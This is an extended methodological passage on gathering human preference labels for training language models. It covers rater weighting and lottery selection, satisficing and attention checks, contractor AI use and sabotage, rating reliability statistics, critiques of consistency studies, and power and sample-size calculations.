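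The correction reduces precision, so the 50 raters now give only as much precision as 42 unweighted raters would. The loss grows quickly when a group is scarce among the raters. If only two raters are over 65 and that group makes up 20% of the population, each of them determines 10% of the result. If no raters are over 65, weighting cannot make up for their absence. Weighting also works only if the older raters resemble other older people, which is doubtful for people who do paid work online. Matching one trait at a time can also leave combinations wrong. For example, a panel could have the right shares of women and of graduates even if all its graduates were men.

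These corrections matter when raters speak for a public, but not when the developer needs experts.

### Choosing raters by lottery

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery that fills quotas for traits such as age and education. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to PRISM's raters, using figures for US adults to set quotas for seven traits. Their algorithm picks the lottery that fills the quotas and gives the person least likely to be selected the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on.

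They used the lottery in two ways. For a "hard panel", they drew 145 people and trained only on those people's comparisons. For a "soft panel", they kept all 1,394 raters but weighted each by their chance of selection. Both methods also stop raters from counting for more because they submitted more comparisons. GPT-5.2 then judged the trained models against 75 principles drawn from proposals and votes by about 1,000 US adults. The hard-panel model won 61.8% of comparisons against a model trained on all of PRISM, and the soft-panel model won 52.0% against the same model.

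The hard panel's larger gain is hard to attribute to representativeness. The soft panel amounts to an average over every panel the lottery could draw, so if matching the population were the main cause, it should have done about as well. Sana and colleagues drew only one hard panel, and it may have been a lucky draw. They also trained on that panel's 5,737 pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full data, although shortening the training didn't change the models' ranking. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US study, so the panel matched American demographics mostly with people recruited elsewhere. Training on ten different panels would show how much the result depends on the draw.

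### Why raters satisfice

A well-chosen rater may still not read the answers carefully. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) introduced the concept of satisficing to survey research. When a question takes substantial effort to answer, some people satisfice by doing only part of the mental work, such as recalling just a few relevant facts. Others do none of it and pick an answer that looks reasonable.

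In this theory, satisficing depends on the difficulty of the task and on the person's ability and motivation. Comparing two long answers about tax law is difficult, especially for a rater who knows little about tax, and motivation may be low by the 300th comparison. Working conditions can worsen all three. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, found a median wage of $15 an hour, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with time targets felt their targets were often too short for accurate work. We would expect satisficing under these conditions, although the survey may overstate how common they are, because a union helped run it and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond.

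Satisficing raters may rely on shortcuts, such as picking the longer answer, instead of guessing. An early survey paper, *Satisficing*, found that satisficing can greatly distort correlations in the data.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(odds of choosing A) = k + m·d

Here d is the difference in quality that a rater would see after careful thought, m is the rater's attention, and k is a default preference, for example for a familiar format. Suppose k is zero. If A is much better (d = 2) but the rater barely reads (m = 0.1), A wins 55% of the time. A also wins 55% of the time if it is slightly better (d = 0.2) and the rater reads closely (m = 1). Standard reward modeling treats both pairs as near ties, although in the first the rater missed a large difference.

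Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. C's flaw is obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 55 times, A beats C 55 times, and B beats C 73 times. The majority is right about every pair, but B has 118 wins in total and A has 110, so the Bradley–Terry model gives B the higher score.

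### Tests, known answers and response times

A qualification test screens raters before they start. Poor screening can be expensive. In a language task reported in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number from local students cost $68.75.

Items with known answers catch raters who stop reading partway through the task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of interview labeling, used four such items, taken from examples on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. In a preference project, a check item could pair an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt. Only easy items are fair checks, so passing them reveals little about how carefully a rater judges a close pair.

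Response times can be recorded for every comparison without extra work. YouGov's *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?* lists speeding among the signs of satisficing, along with failed attention checks and choosing the same option many times in a row. Reading two 300-word answers takes most people more than two minutes, so a choice after ten seconds looks suspicious, but an expert may see a fatal error in the first line. In a dataset of simple visual choices, Xing found that response times carried information about how far apart the options were, so a fast choice may just reflect an easy pair. Comparing raters' times on the same pairs is therefore better than setting a single cutoff.

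Data can be poor even with safeguards. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 US crowdworkers to label texts from published studies. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots, yet language models agreed with human coders more than the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers may have lacked training as much as attention, and these safeguards do not address a lack of training.

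### Measuring and rewarding care

Companies also have reviewers or experts repeat some of a rater's comparisons and count how often they agree with the rater. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this works poorly for preferences. In their model, a rater judges each comparison carefully with probability q and otherwise picks at random. Careful raters split the same way the population does, such as 60–40 on a given pair.

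Suppose a careful rater and an expert each have a 60% chance of preferring answer A. They agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a rater who always guesses agrees with the expert 50% of the time. Agreement with the expert therefore barely distinguishes the careful rater from the guesser, and using it as a check penalizes the careful rater for honest disagreement. When the careful rater and the expert each have a 90% chance of preferring A, they agree 82% of the time, so the check is much more informative.

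Liu and colleagues analyzed four public datasets and estimated that, in three of them, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater. Raters in the hypothetical project make only 400 comparisons each, so the experts could end up redoing most of the work.

Liu and colleagues propose showing each rater some comparisons twice instead:

P(same choice both times) = 1/2 + q(1 − r)/2

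The term r accounts for attentive raters who sometimes change their minds. If r is 0.1, a rater who never guesses repeats 95% of choices, one who guesses a fifth of the time repeats 86%, and one who always guesses repeats 50%. This method needs no expert and does not penalize unusual opinions.

The weakness of checking raters with repeated comparisons is that it assumes careless raters choose at random. A rater or AI judge that always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, even if the answers swap places the second time. As the title of *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* indicates, satisficing can make data look more consistent than they should.

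The developer can also tie pay to the results. Suppose each rater in the hypothetical project sees 40 comparisons twice. One scheme pays an $80 bonus to anyone who repeats at least 36 choices, and a linear scheme pays $2 for each repeated choice. With r still at 0.1, a fully careful rater has about a 5% chance of missing the bonus, while a rater who guesses a fifth of the time has a 32% chance of getting it. Under the linear scheme, the careful rater would earn $76 on average and the rater who sometimes guesses would earn $69.

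Liu and colleagues prove that additional checks help more under linear pay than under a bonus. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay, where n is the number of repeated comparisons, and in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the loss to a quarter with linear pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus.

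These proofs assume idealized raters who dislike risk and choose how hard to work once they know the pay scheme. Real raters who are paid for consistency might adopt a simple rule, such as always picking the longer response. Pay should therefore also depend on how well raters do on items with known answers, including some where the longer response is clearly worse.

### AI use and sabotage

Raters can now use a chatbot to do their work. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing so. The article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), relies mainly on leaked internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said on the record that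 it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

One of the leaked documents contains instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work. These reviewers must not use detection software, which the document describes as unreliable, or tell people why they are under suspicion. They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Possible signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Cox had earlier described Project Lily, in which OpenAI contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations.

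The interviews cannot show how common AI use is. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. Their most common clues were writing style and unusually fast completion, and only five had used detection software. Some of the others may have missed it, since researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often than those with one or two.

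Reviewers have even less evidence of chatbot use in a comparison than in written text, because a click has no writing style. A rater who copies a chatbot's choices could also pass attention checks and give mostly the same answers when comparisons are repeated. The developer would then have paid at least a hundred times what AI judgments should cost, and the data would contain AI biases such as the strong preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

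Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. They doubted that this made much difference, which is reasonable for one rater among many. If careful raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, and one of 50 raters always picks the answer a careful rater would reject, the group still picks the better answer 78.8% of the time. With five such saboteurs, the figure falls to 74%, compared with 77% if those five simply guess. A saboteur therefore does twice as much damage as someone who guesses. In a dataset where five people supply half the comparisons, a single saboteur among them could do as much harm as five among these 50.

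A rater who reliably picks the worse answer will pass a consistency check. Items with known answers can catch this, unless the rater recognizes those items and answers them honestly.

### How checks can bias the data

Every check also removes some careful raters, and they may differ from those who remain. Screening raters against the designers' labels can remove an opinion from the data, as in the earlier example of detailed and brief answers. Items that seem neutral can do the same. If the "right" answer explains how to take a legal drug and the "wrong" one refuses, an attentive rater may fail out of caution. Recruitment filters also affect who takes part. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* required some college education and an approval rating of at least 95%. Approval ratings partly reflect whether earlier clients liked a rater's judgments.

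Exclusions are especially risky after a developer has assigned raters to experimental conditions. Suppose 25 raters get long guidelines and 25 get short ones. Each group has 15 careful raters, who pick model A 50% of the time, and 10 hurried raters, who pick it 70% of the time because its answers are longer. The guidelines change nobody's choices, so A wins 58% of the time in both groups. But the long guidelines tire the hurried raters, and all 10 fail an attention check, compared with two of the hurried raters in the other group. After the developer excludes the raters who failed, A wins 50% of the time with the long guidelines and 57% with the short ones. The developer would wrongly conclude that the long guidelines made raters less likely to pick A.

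Testing raters before assigning them avoids this problem. If the developer excludes raters after assignment, it should compare how many people each group lost and also report the result for everyone originally assigned. Lopsided exclusions, like those in the steering experiment described earlier, are a warning sign. The developer should set the exclusion rules before seeing the data.

### A worked example: who remains after a check

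Suppose 10 of the 50 raters are careless, and a check catches 80% of careless raters but also removes 5% of careful ones. The check removes eight careless raters and two careful ones, leaving two careless and 38 careful. If careful raters pick model A 60% of the time and careless ones guess, A's share rises from 58% to 59.5%.

The same check is less useful when fewer raters are careless. The table gives the average results.

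| Careless raters before the check | Careless raters after the check | Share of removed raters who were careful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 75% |

In the last row, three of every four raters who lose their jobs were doing the work properly.

The improvement to 59.5% also depends on wrongful removals falling randomly among careful raters. Suppose 20 of the 40 careful raters like detailed answers and pick A 80% of the time, while the other 20 like brief answers and pick A 40% of the time. If all the wrongful removals fall on the second group, each check removes 10% of it. After six weekly checks with no replacements, about 11 of those 20 would remain, and A's share among careful raters would have risen from 60% to 66%, a larger error than the careless raters caused.

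Removing only raters who fail two different checks would reduce wrongful removals to 0.25% per round while still catching 64% of careless raters, provided the checks' errors are independent. Two sets of known-answer items based on the same disputed opinion would not meet that condition. A better second check would be the rater's response times or a short conversation with the rater about some of their choices.

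## Repeating comparisons to see how stable the judgments are

A rater who passes every check may still choose answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday when shown the same pair. Most preference datasets can't reveal this, because raters seldom judge the same pair twice. Repeated comparisons, which the previous section used to catch raters who guess, can also show how often a careful rater would make the same choice again.

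### Agreement, consistency and averages

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and it depends on what changes between measurements. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 pairs twice, a week apart. Comparing one rater's choices with the other's measures agreement between raters, while comparing a rater's first choices with the same rater's second choices measures consistency over time. Raters can be consistent without agreeing. In the job-loss example, the rater who wants actionable answers and the rater who wants emotional support are both perfectly consistent but never agree. A developer may also want to know whether the average of many raters' judgments would be the same with different raters, and that average can be reliable even when the individual judgments are not.

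Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two people will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 74% of pairs, and each picks model A 80% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.06 / 0.32, or 0.19. Suppose the analysts then relabel the same choices as "answer 1" and "answer 2", with a coin toss deciding which model is which in each pair. Each rater now picks answer 1 about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.48. The higher kappa includes agreement that comes from both raters usually favoring model A, which the lower one excludes. Analysts who report kappa should therefore state how they labeled the choices.

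Fleiss' kappa is a related statistic for larger groups of judges. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, used both Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa to compare eight AI judges. When the advertisements carried a "sponsored" label, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 65% of the time on average, but their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.40.

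The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average will be:

reliability of the average of k labels = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single label. If r is 0.30, 30% of the variation in labels reflects real differences between the items, and the rest depends on who judged them and when. Averaging three labels raises the reliability to 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56, and averaging ten raises it to 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. When 15 people judge translations in the same order, as in the study described earlier, they share an error that averaging does not remove.

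### When there is no settled opinion to find

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues and answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

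Other people do have reasons for their answers, but the reasons depend on how the question is asked. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people one gamble with a high chance of a modest win and another with a low chance of a larger win. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic (1995) argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people often form a preference while answering, based on what the question brings to mind. Such a preference reveals something about what a rater values, but a different wording or context might have produced a different choice.

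Both can make raters reverse their choices when they see a pair again, but so can a settled preference between two close answers. If a rater picks A with probability p each time:

P(reversal) = 2 × p × (1 − p)

A rater who prefers A 75% of the time will reverse 37.5% of repeated choices, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. When the two answers' scores differ by 3, the model predicts only 9% reversals. Frequent reversals are therefore more worrying when one answer is clearly better.

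### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable judgments in two public datasets. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had people score chatbot replies. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100 on how harmful a helpful answer would be.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater scored one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and another such request 0.

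Both of these datasets contain ratings rather than comparisons. A person who becomes stricter during the day may lower the scores of both answers in a pair and still prefer the same one. Inconsistency in ratings may therefore overstate how often raters would reverse a comparison.

The PRISM figure has further problems. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the replies differed, so different scores may have been correct. The other 65 pairs had identical replies, but only 44 of them also came from the same model. Those 44 can't provide a rate of inconsistency either, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart.

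Some of the 44 may be identical replies scored twice in one sitting, not repeats over time. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, that participants scored two new replies from the same model at each turn after the first, and the model could have written the same reply twice. This probably explains one published case, in which the model was replying to a remark about insurrection that few people would type twice word for word. In four of the nine published PRISM examples, one score is exactly 50, which could mean that some participants left a slider at its midpoint.

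Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based this partly on whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so they counted every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude. This interpretation is sensible, but it isn't independent evidence that the raters had no opinion.

In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful in four of these pairs, so some of the 240 "inconsistent" scores reflect a difference they expected raters to notice. The three pairs they considered equivalent are more informative about how stable the judgments are.

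| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the averages barely differed because the changes went in both directions. For the reactor prompts, the changes did not cancel out, and this may have been because the wording shifted people's judgments or because the prompts were not equivalent. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the higher-scoring reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, which some raters may have considered more reckless. Three pairs are too few to show how often inconsistency averages out.

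Some people clearly do give similar prompts very different scores, but the 15-point threshold also affects how common this appears. In a wider set of 3,000 PluriHarms pairs, 31% were inconsistent when the cutoff was one standard deviation of the rater's own score differences, but only 15% were when it was two standard deviations.

### Whether inconsistent raters are also more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases harm judgments in one direction, which would be more serious than random noise. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

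inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance in random groups of the same rater's scores

The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. They report that filtering out these raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

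However, the ratio does not use repeated items. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to very harmful, so a rater whose scores vary within a theme may be noticing real differences between prompts.

The top of the scale could also make strict raters look consistent. Suppose 30 of the 150 prompts are clearly harmless, 90 are borderline and 30 are clearly harmful. A strict rater gives the harmless prompts 10 and everything else 100. A lenient rater gives the clearly harmful prompts 100 and everything else 10. Each rater would repeat the same scores if asked again. In a theme with eight borderline prompts and two clearly harmful ones, the strict rater scores all ten at 100, so the ratio is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. The lenient rater's scores vary about as much as in a random group, so the ratio is about 1, which counts as having little or no structure.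 Across all 150 prompts, the strict rater's average score is 82 and the lenient rater's is 28, so the measure would link inconsistency to leniency even though neither rater is inconsistent.

The appendices do not rule this out. Dividing by each rater's own variance corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale, but it does not fix the problem in this example. The researchers could test their claim directly by having the same people score the same prompts again.

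The 18.6% figure also needs care because it seems to add two results together. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 of 150, or 18.7%. If the headline figure is this sum, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. This filter removed half of all raters and left a stricter group. Li and colleagues had also aimed to draw 64% of prompts from the middle three of 11 harm levels, where a modest shift in scores can change the majority.

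### Noise and inattention as explanations

One objection to the study is that inconsistencies average out in a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that systematic ones do not. Their best evidence is the reactor prompts, although these may differ in substance. The apparent leniency of inconsistent raters is weaker evidence because of the problems with the ratio.

Another objection is that developers can add terms for unreliable raters and difficult items to the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers respond that different causes of unstable judgments need different remedies. A developer might exclude non-attitudes, reword questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix an interface that confuses people, but a single noise term does not distinguish between these cases. This is a good reason to find out why judgments vary, though repeated scores alone often won't reveal the cause.

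Inattention is a simpler explanation, but it probably accounts for only some of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks and scored clear cases consistently. The PluriHarms data partly support this. Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 participants for failing any of three attention checks, and the remaining 100 gave clearly harmful prompts an average score of 92 and clearly harmless ones 7, so they were not clicking at random. But someone can pass three checks and still skim other prompts in a task that typically took 65 minutes. In PRISM, the researchers attribute four of the 44 cases to confusion or careless reading, including a score of 91 for a chatbot that merely repeated the user's words.

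### Disagreement among experts

Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental-health questions on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. They had first attended a 90-minute session to practice and discuss the scales.

A single psychiatrist's scores had a reliability of 0.27 overall, ranging from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. The average of all three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.525, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers that risked punishing behavior linked to ADHD.

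Ratings of how well an answer acknowledged the limits of AI had the lowest reliability. One psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the answer recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds.

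Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, was −0.203 for this quality, so agreement was worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. However, one person always being stricter can be enough to make alpha negative. The other reliability estimate for this quality was slightly positive (0.087), so the psychiatrists did not generally rank the answers in opposite orders. Constant strictness also wouldn't change which of two answers a psychiatrist preferred, so the psychiatrists might agree more often if they compared answers instead of scoring them.

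The psychiatrists did not score any answers twice, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement came from lasting differences in approach and how much from scores that would have changed on another day.

### Stable averages from unstable judgments

*PRISM-X* tests individual consistency more directly. The researchers brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them talk to four models in each of four conversations. After each conversation, participants ranked the models and also rated them from 0 to 100. The rankings and ratings agreed on the favorite only 68.8% of the time, even though participants gave both within minutes. Yet first choices, rankings, ratings and hypothetical bids for a subscription all put the four models in the same order overall.

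Participants' general views seemed more stable. When shown the description of good AI behavior they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, 47% edited it when given the chance, and agreeing with one's own words is easier than making the same judgment again. A person can have a lasting view of how chatbots should behave and still be unsure which of two answers fits it better.

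*LLMAdBench* shows how reproducible an average can be. Raters compared answers that differed mainly in whether an advertisement appeared before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Ai and colleagues randomly split the 258 conversations in half, estimated a score for each advertisement position within each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 100 times and used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full dataset. For overall preference, this split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they were not.

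This high figure describes the average ranking of four positions. It does not show that individual raters were consistent, because the researchers split the data by conversation, so the same raters could contribute to both halves. Raters disliked advertisements at the start of an answer, and with only four positions, one strong effect like this can produce a high correlation. Individual choices were much harder to predict. After training on the other conversations, an AI judge matched the human choice of A, B or tie only 51% of the time with labeled advertisements and 56% with unlabeled ones. The judge's limitations may explain some of those errors, but the results are consistent with noisy individual choices around a stable average.

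So in the hypothetical project, a stable estimate of how often model A wins would not show that the individual labels are reliable. Noisy labels can matter more for a reward model, because although it also averages across many comparisons, it has to learn from relatively few examples of any particular kind of request.

### A repeat design for the hypothetical project

The developer could reserve 1,000 of the 20,000 comparisons for repeats. Each of the 50 raters would see 20 of their earlier pairs again, chosen at random from every topic. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between the two showings, and a separate session where possible, so that raters do not answer from memory. The guidelines should stay the same between showings, because a rater who reverses a choice after a rule change may be right to do so.

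If raters reverse 200 of the 1,000 choices, the reversal rate is 20%. Treating the repeats as independent gives this margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) = 2.5 percentage points

The rate is therefore probably between 17.5% and 22.5%. With only 200 repeats, the margin of error would be 5.5 points. Raters differ in consistency, which makes the estimate less precise for raters in general. If their true reversal rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for 1,000 repeats grows to about 3.7 points.

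The design gives much less information about any one rater. Someone who reverses four of 20 choices could plausibly have a true reversal rate from about 8% to 42%. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough to estimate individual consistency reliably, but this seems optimistic. Twenty repeats can help identify someone who is guessing, but they can't reliably rank careful raters.

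Half of the repeats should also swap the positions of the two answers. If raters reverse many more choices in the swapped repeats than in the others, position is probably affecting their choices. With 500 repeats of each kind, the difference between the two reversal rates has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a small position effect could go unnoticed.

A 20% reversal rate could mean that raters have an 89% chance of picking their preferred answer in every pair, or that they are certain about 60% of pairs and guess on the rest. The developer can check whether reversals are concentrated in pairs that other raters also found close. Having a second rater judge the same 1,000 pairs would also let the developer compare how often raters disagree with themselves and with each other.

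| Same rater reverses | Two raters disagree | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | Most disagreement is momentary, so more labels per pair would average it out. |
| 20% | 40% | Raters have lasting differences. Interview them to find out whether they value different things or interpret the question differently. |
| 45% | 47% | Raters are close to guessing. The answers may be too similar, or the raters may be careless or have no opinion. |

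When a careful rater reverses a choice on a repeated comparison, the developer should keep both choices. In the Bradley–Terry loss, two opposite choices pull the scores together, just as a tie does. Deleting these pairs would remove many of the closest comparisons and make raters' preferences look stronger than they are.

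## Calculating how many raters and comparisons are needed

How much data a developer should collect depends on what the data are for. To find out whether raters prefer model A to model B, the developer only needs enough comparisons to distinguish A's share of wins from 50%. Training a reward model requires comparisons that help it score answers nobody has rated. If A wins 95% of the time, 100 comparisons are enough to show that raters prefer it, but a reward model would learn very little from them. A reward model can still learn from which answers won when A and B are equally good, even though no number of comparisons would identify a better model.

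### The sample size for a win rate

Suppose raters would pick model A in 52% of all possible comparisons. In a sample of n independent comparisons, the observed share typically misses the true share by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. At the usual 5% significance level, the developer declares a preference only if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true share were exactly that far away, the observed share would fall short half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. With δ as the distance from 50%:

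δ = 2.80 × 0.5 / √n, so n = 2.80² / (4δ²) = 1.96 / δ²

For a 52% win rate, δ is 0.02 and n is about 4,900. For 90% power, 2.63 replaces the 1.96 in the last formula.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of comparisons needed. These figures exclude ties, so if a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, the developer needs about 6,100 to get 4,900 with a winner.

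### How small a difference to plan for

If a developer plans for a larger difference than actually exists, the study will be too small to detect it. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tested how often people chose a personalized response. Its 34 participants were enough to detect a rate of about 74%, but the observed rate was 62%. Detecting that rate would take about 136 independent participants. The researchers sensibly treated the result as descriptive.

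*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined the size of preference differences in existing data, including 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the time, so 26 votes would give 90% power. Six pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and these typically needed about 500 votes. In the Arena data, only a minority of pairs needed far more judgments than researchers usually collect, although the abstract says this of most comparisons. Still, a developer comparing two versions of the same model may well see a nearly even split.

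The paper reports similar near-ties in 14% of image comparisons and 41% of comparisons between coding models. These figures are less reliable because some comparisons had as few as ten votes. With ten votes, the result for two equally good models would be more than 10 percentage points from an even split about a third of the time.

The paper recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the difference between two models. In its example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, so the full study needs 731 judgments. But the margin of error on that 56% is about 14 points. The true rate could be 70%, which takes only 66 judgments to detect, or 50%, in which case there is no difference to detect. A pilot can identify a large difference, but if the difference may be small, the developer should make the study large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision.

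The paper proves a limit on how much money a developer can save by concentrating on prompts that separate the models well. The information in each judgment grows with the square of δ for that type of prompt, and the whole difference between the models might lie in a type the developer neglects. In this worst case, no allocation beats giving each type its natural share of the judgments by more than a constant factor.

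When two models differ mainly on a few types of prompt, it can help to run a small trial on every type and then focus on the most promising ones. In a replay of existing votes, this raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts, but did not help on Arena. The theorem also concerns whether the models differ on any type of prompt, even if A's lead in coding cancels B's lead in writing. A developer who wants the overall win rate has to keep the prompts in realistic proportions or weight the results to restore them.

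The paper also argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect, but its evidence is mixed. With equal numbers of votes, models were easier to tell apart on MT-Bench than on Arena, but in the full data the median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than on Arena (32.1).

Evaluations of earlier translation and summarization systems also often had too little data to detect small differences reliably. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) analyzed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 1,200 judgments. Most of the differences were too small to detect reliably, and increasing statistical power notably required at least two to three times as many judgments. Typical summarization studies used 50 to 100 test documents. For summarization systems of similar quality, *Revisiting the Gold Standard*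 (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) estimated a power of about 20% with 100 documents and 50% with 500.

Wei and colleagues proposed checking the results at a few planned points and stopping early if the winner is clear. In their data, this required 18% fewer judgments for the same statistical power. Each check has to use a stricter significance threshold, because a developer who keeps testing until the result is significant will find too many false winners.

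### Why 20,000 comparisons can be worth fewer than 1,000

The formula assumes independent comparisons, but a rater who likes model A's style will tend to pick A again and again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variation in judgments that comes from stable differences between raters. If each rater makes m comparisons, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

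design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.05 in the hypothetical project. If raters pick A 50% of the time on average, their individual rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of raters pick A between 39% and 61% of the time. With 400 comparisons per rater, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.05, or 20.95. The 20,000 comparisons therefore give about as much precision as 955 independent ones.

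Collecting more comparisons from the same raters barely helps. If each rater made 4,000 comparisons instead of 400, the effective number of comparisons would rise only from 955 to 995. It can never exceed the number of raters divided by ρ, which is 1,000 for these 50 raters.

With 955 effective comparisons, a true win rate of 52% would produce a significant result less than a quarter of the time. If the two models were equally good, ignoring the clustering and treating all 20,000 comparisons as independent would produce a significant result about two times in three.

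Spreading the same 20,000 comparisons over more people makes them much more informative:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Effective comparisons | Smallest win rate detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 955 | 54.5% |
| 100 | 200 | 1,826 | 53.3% |
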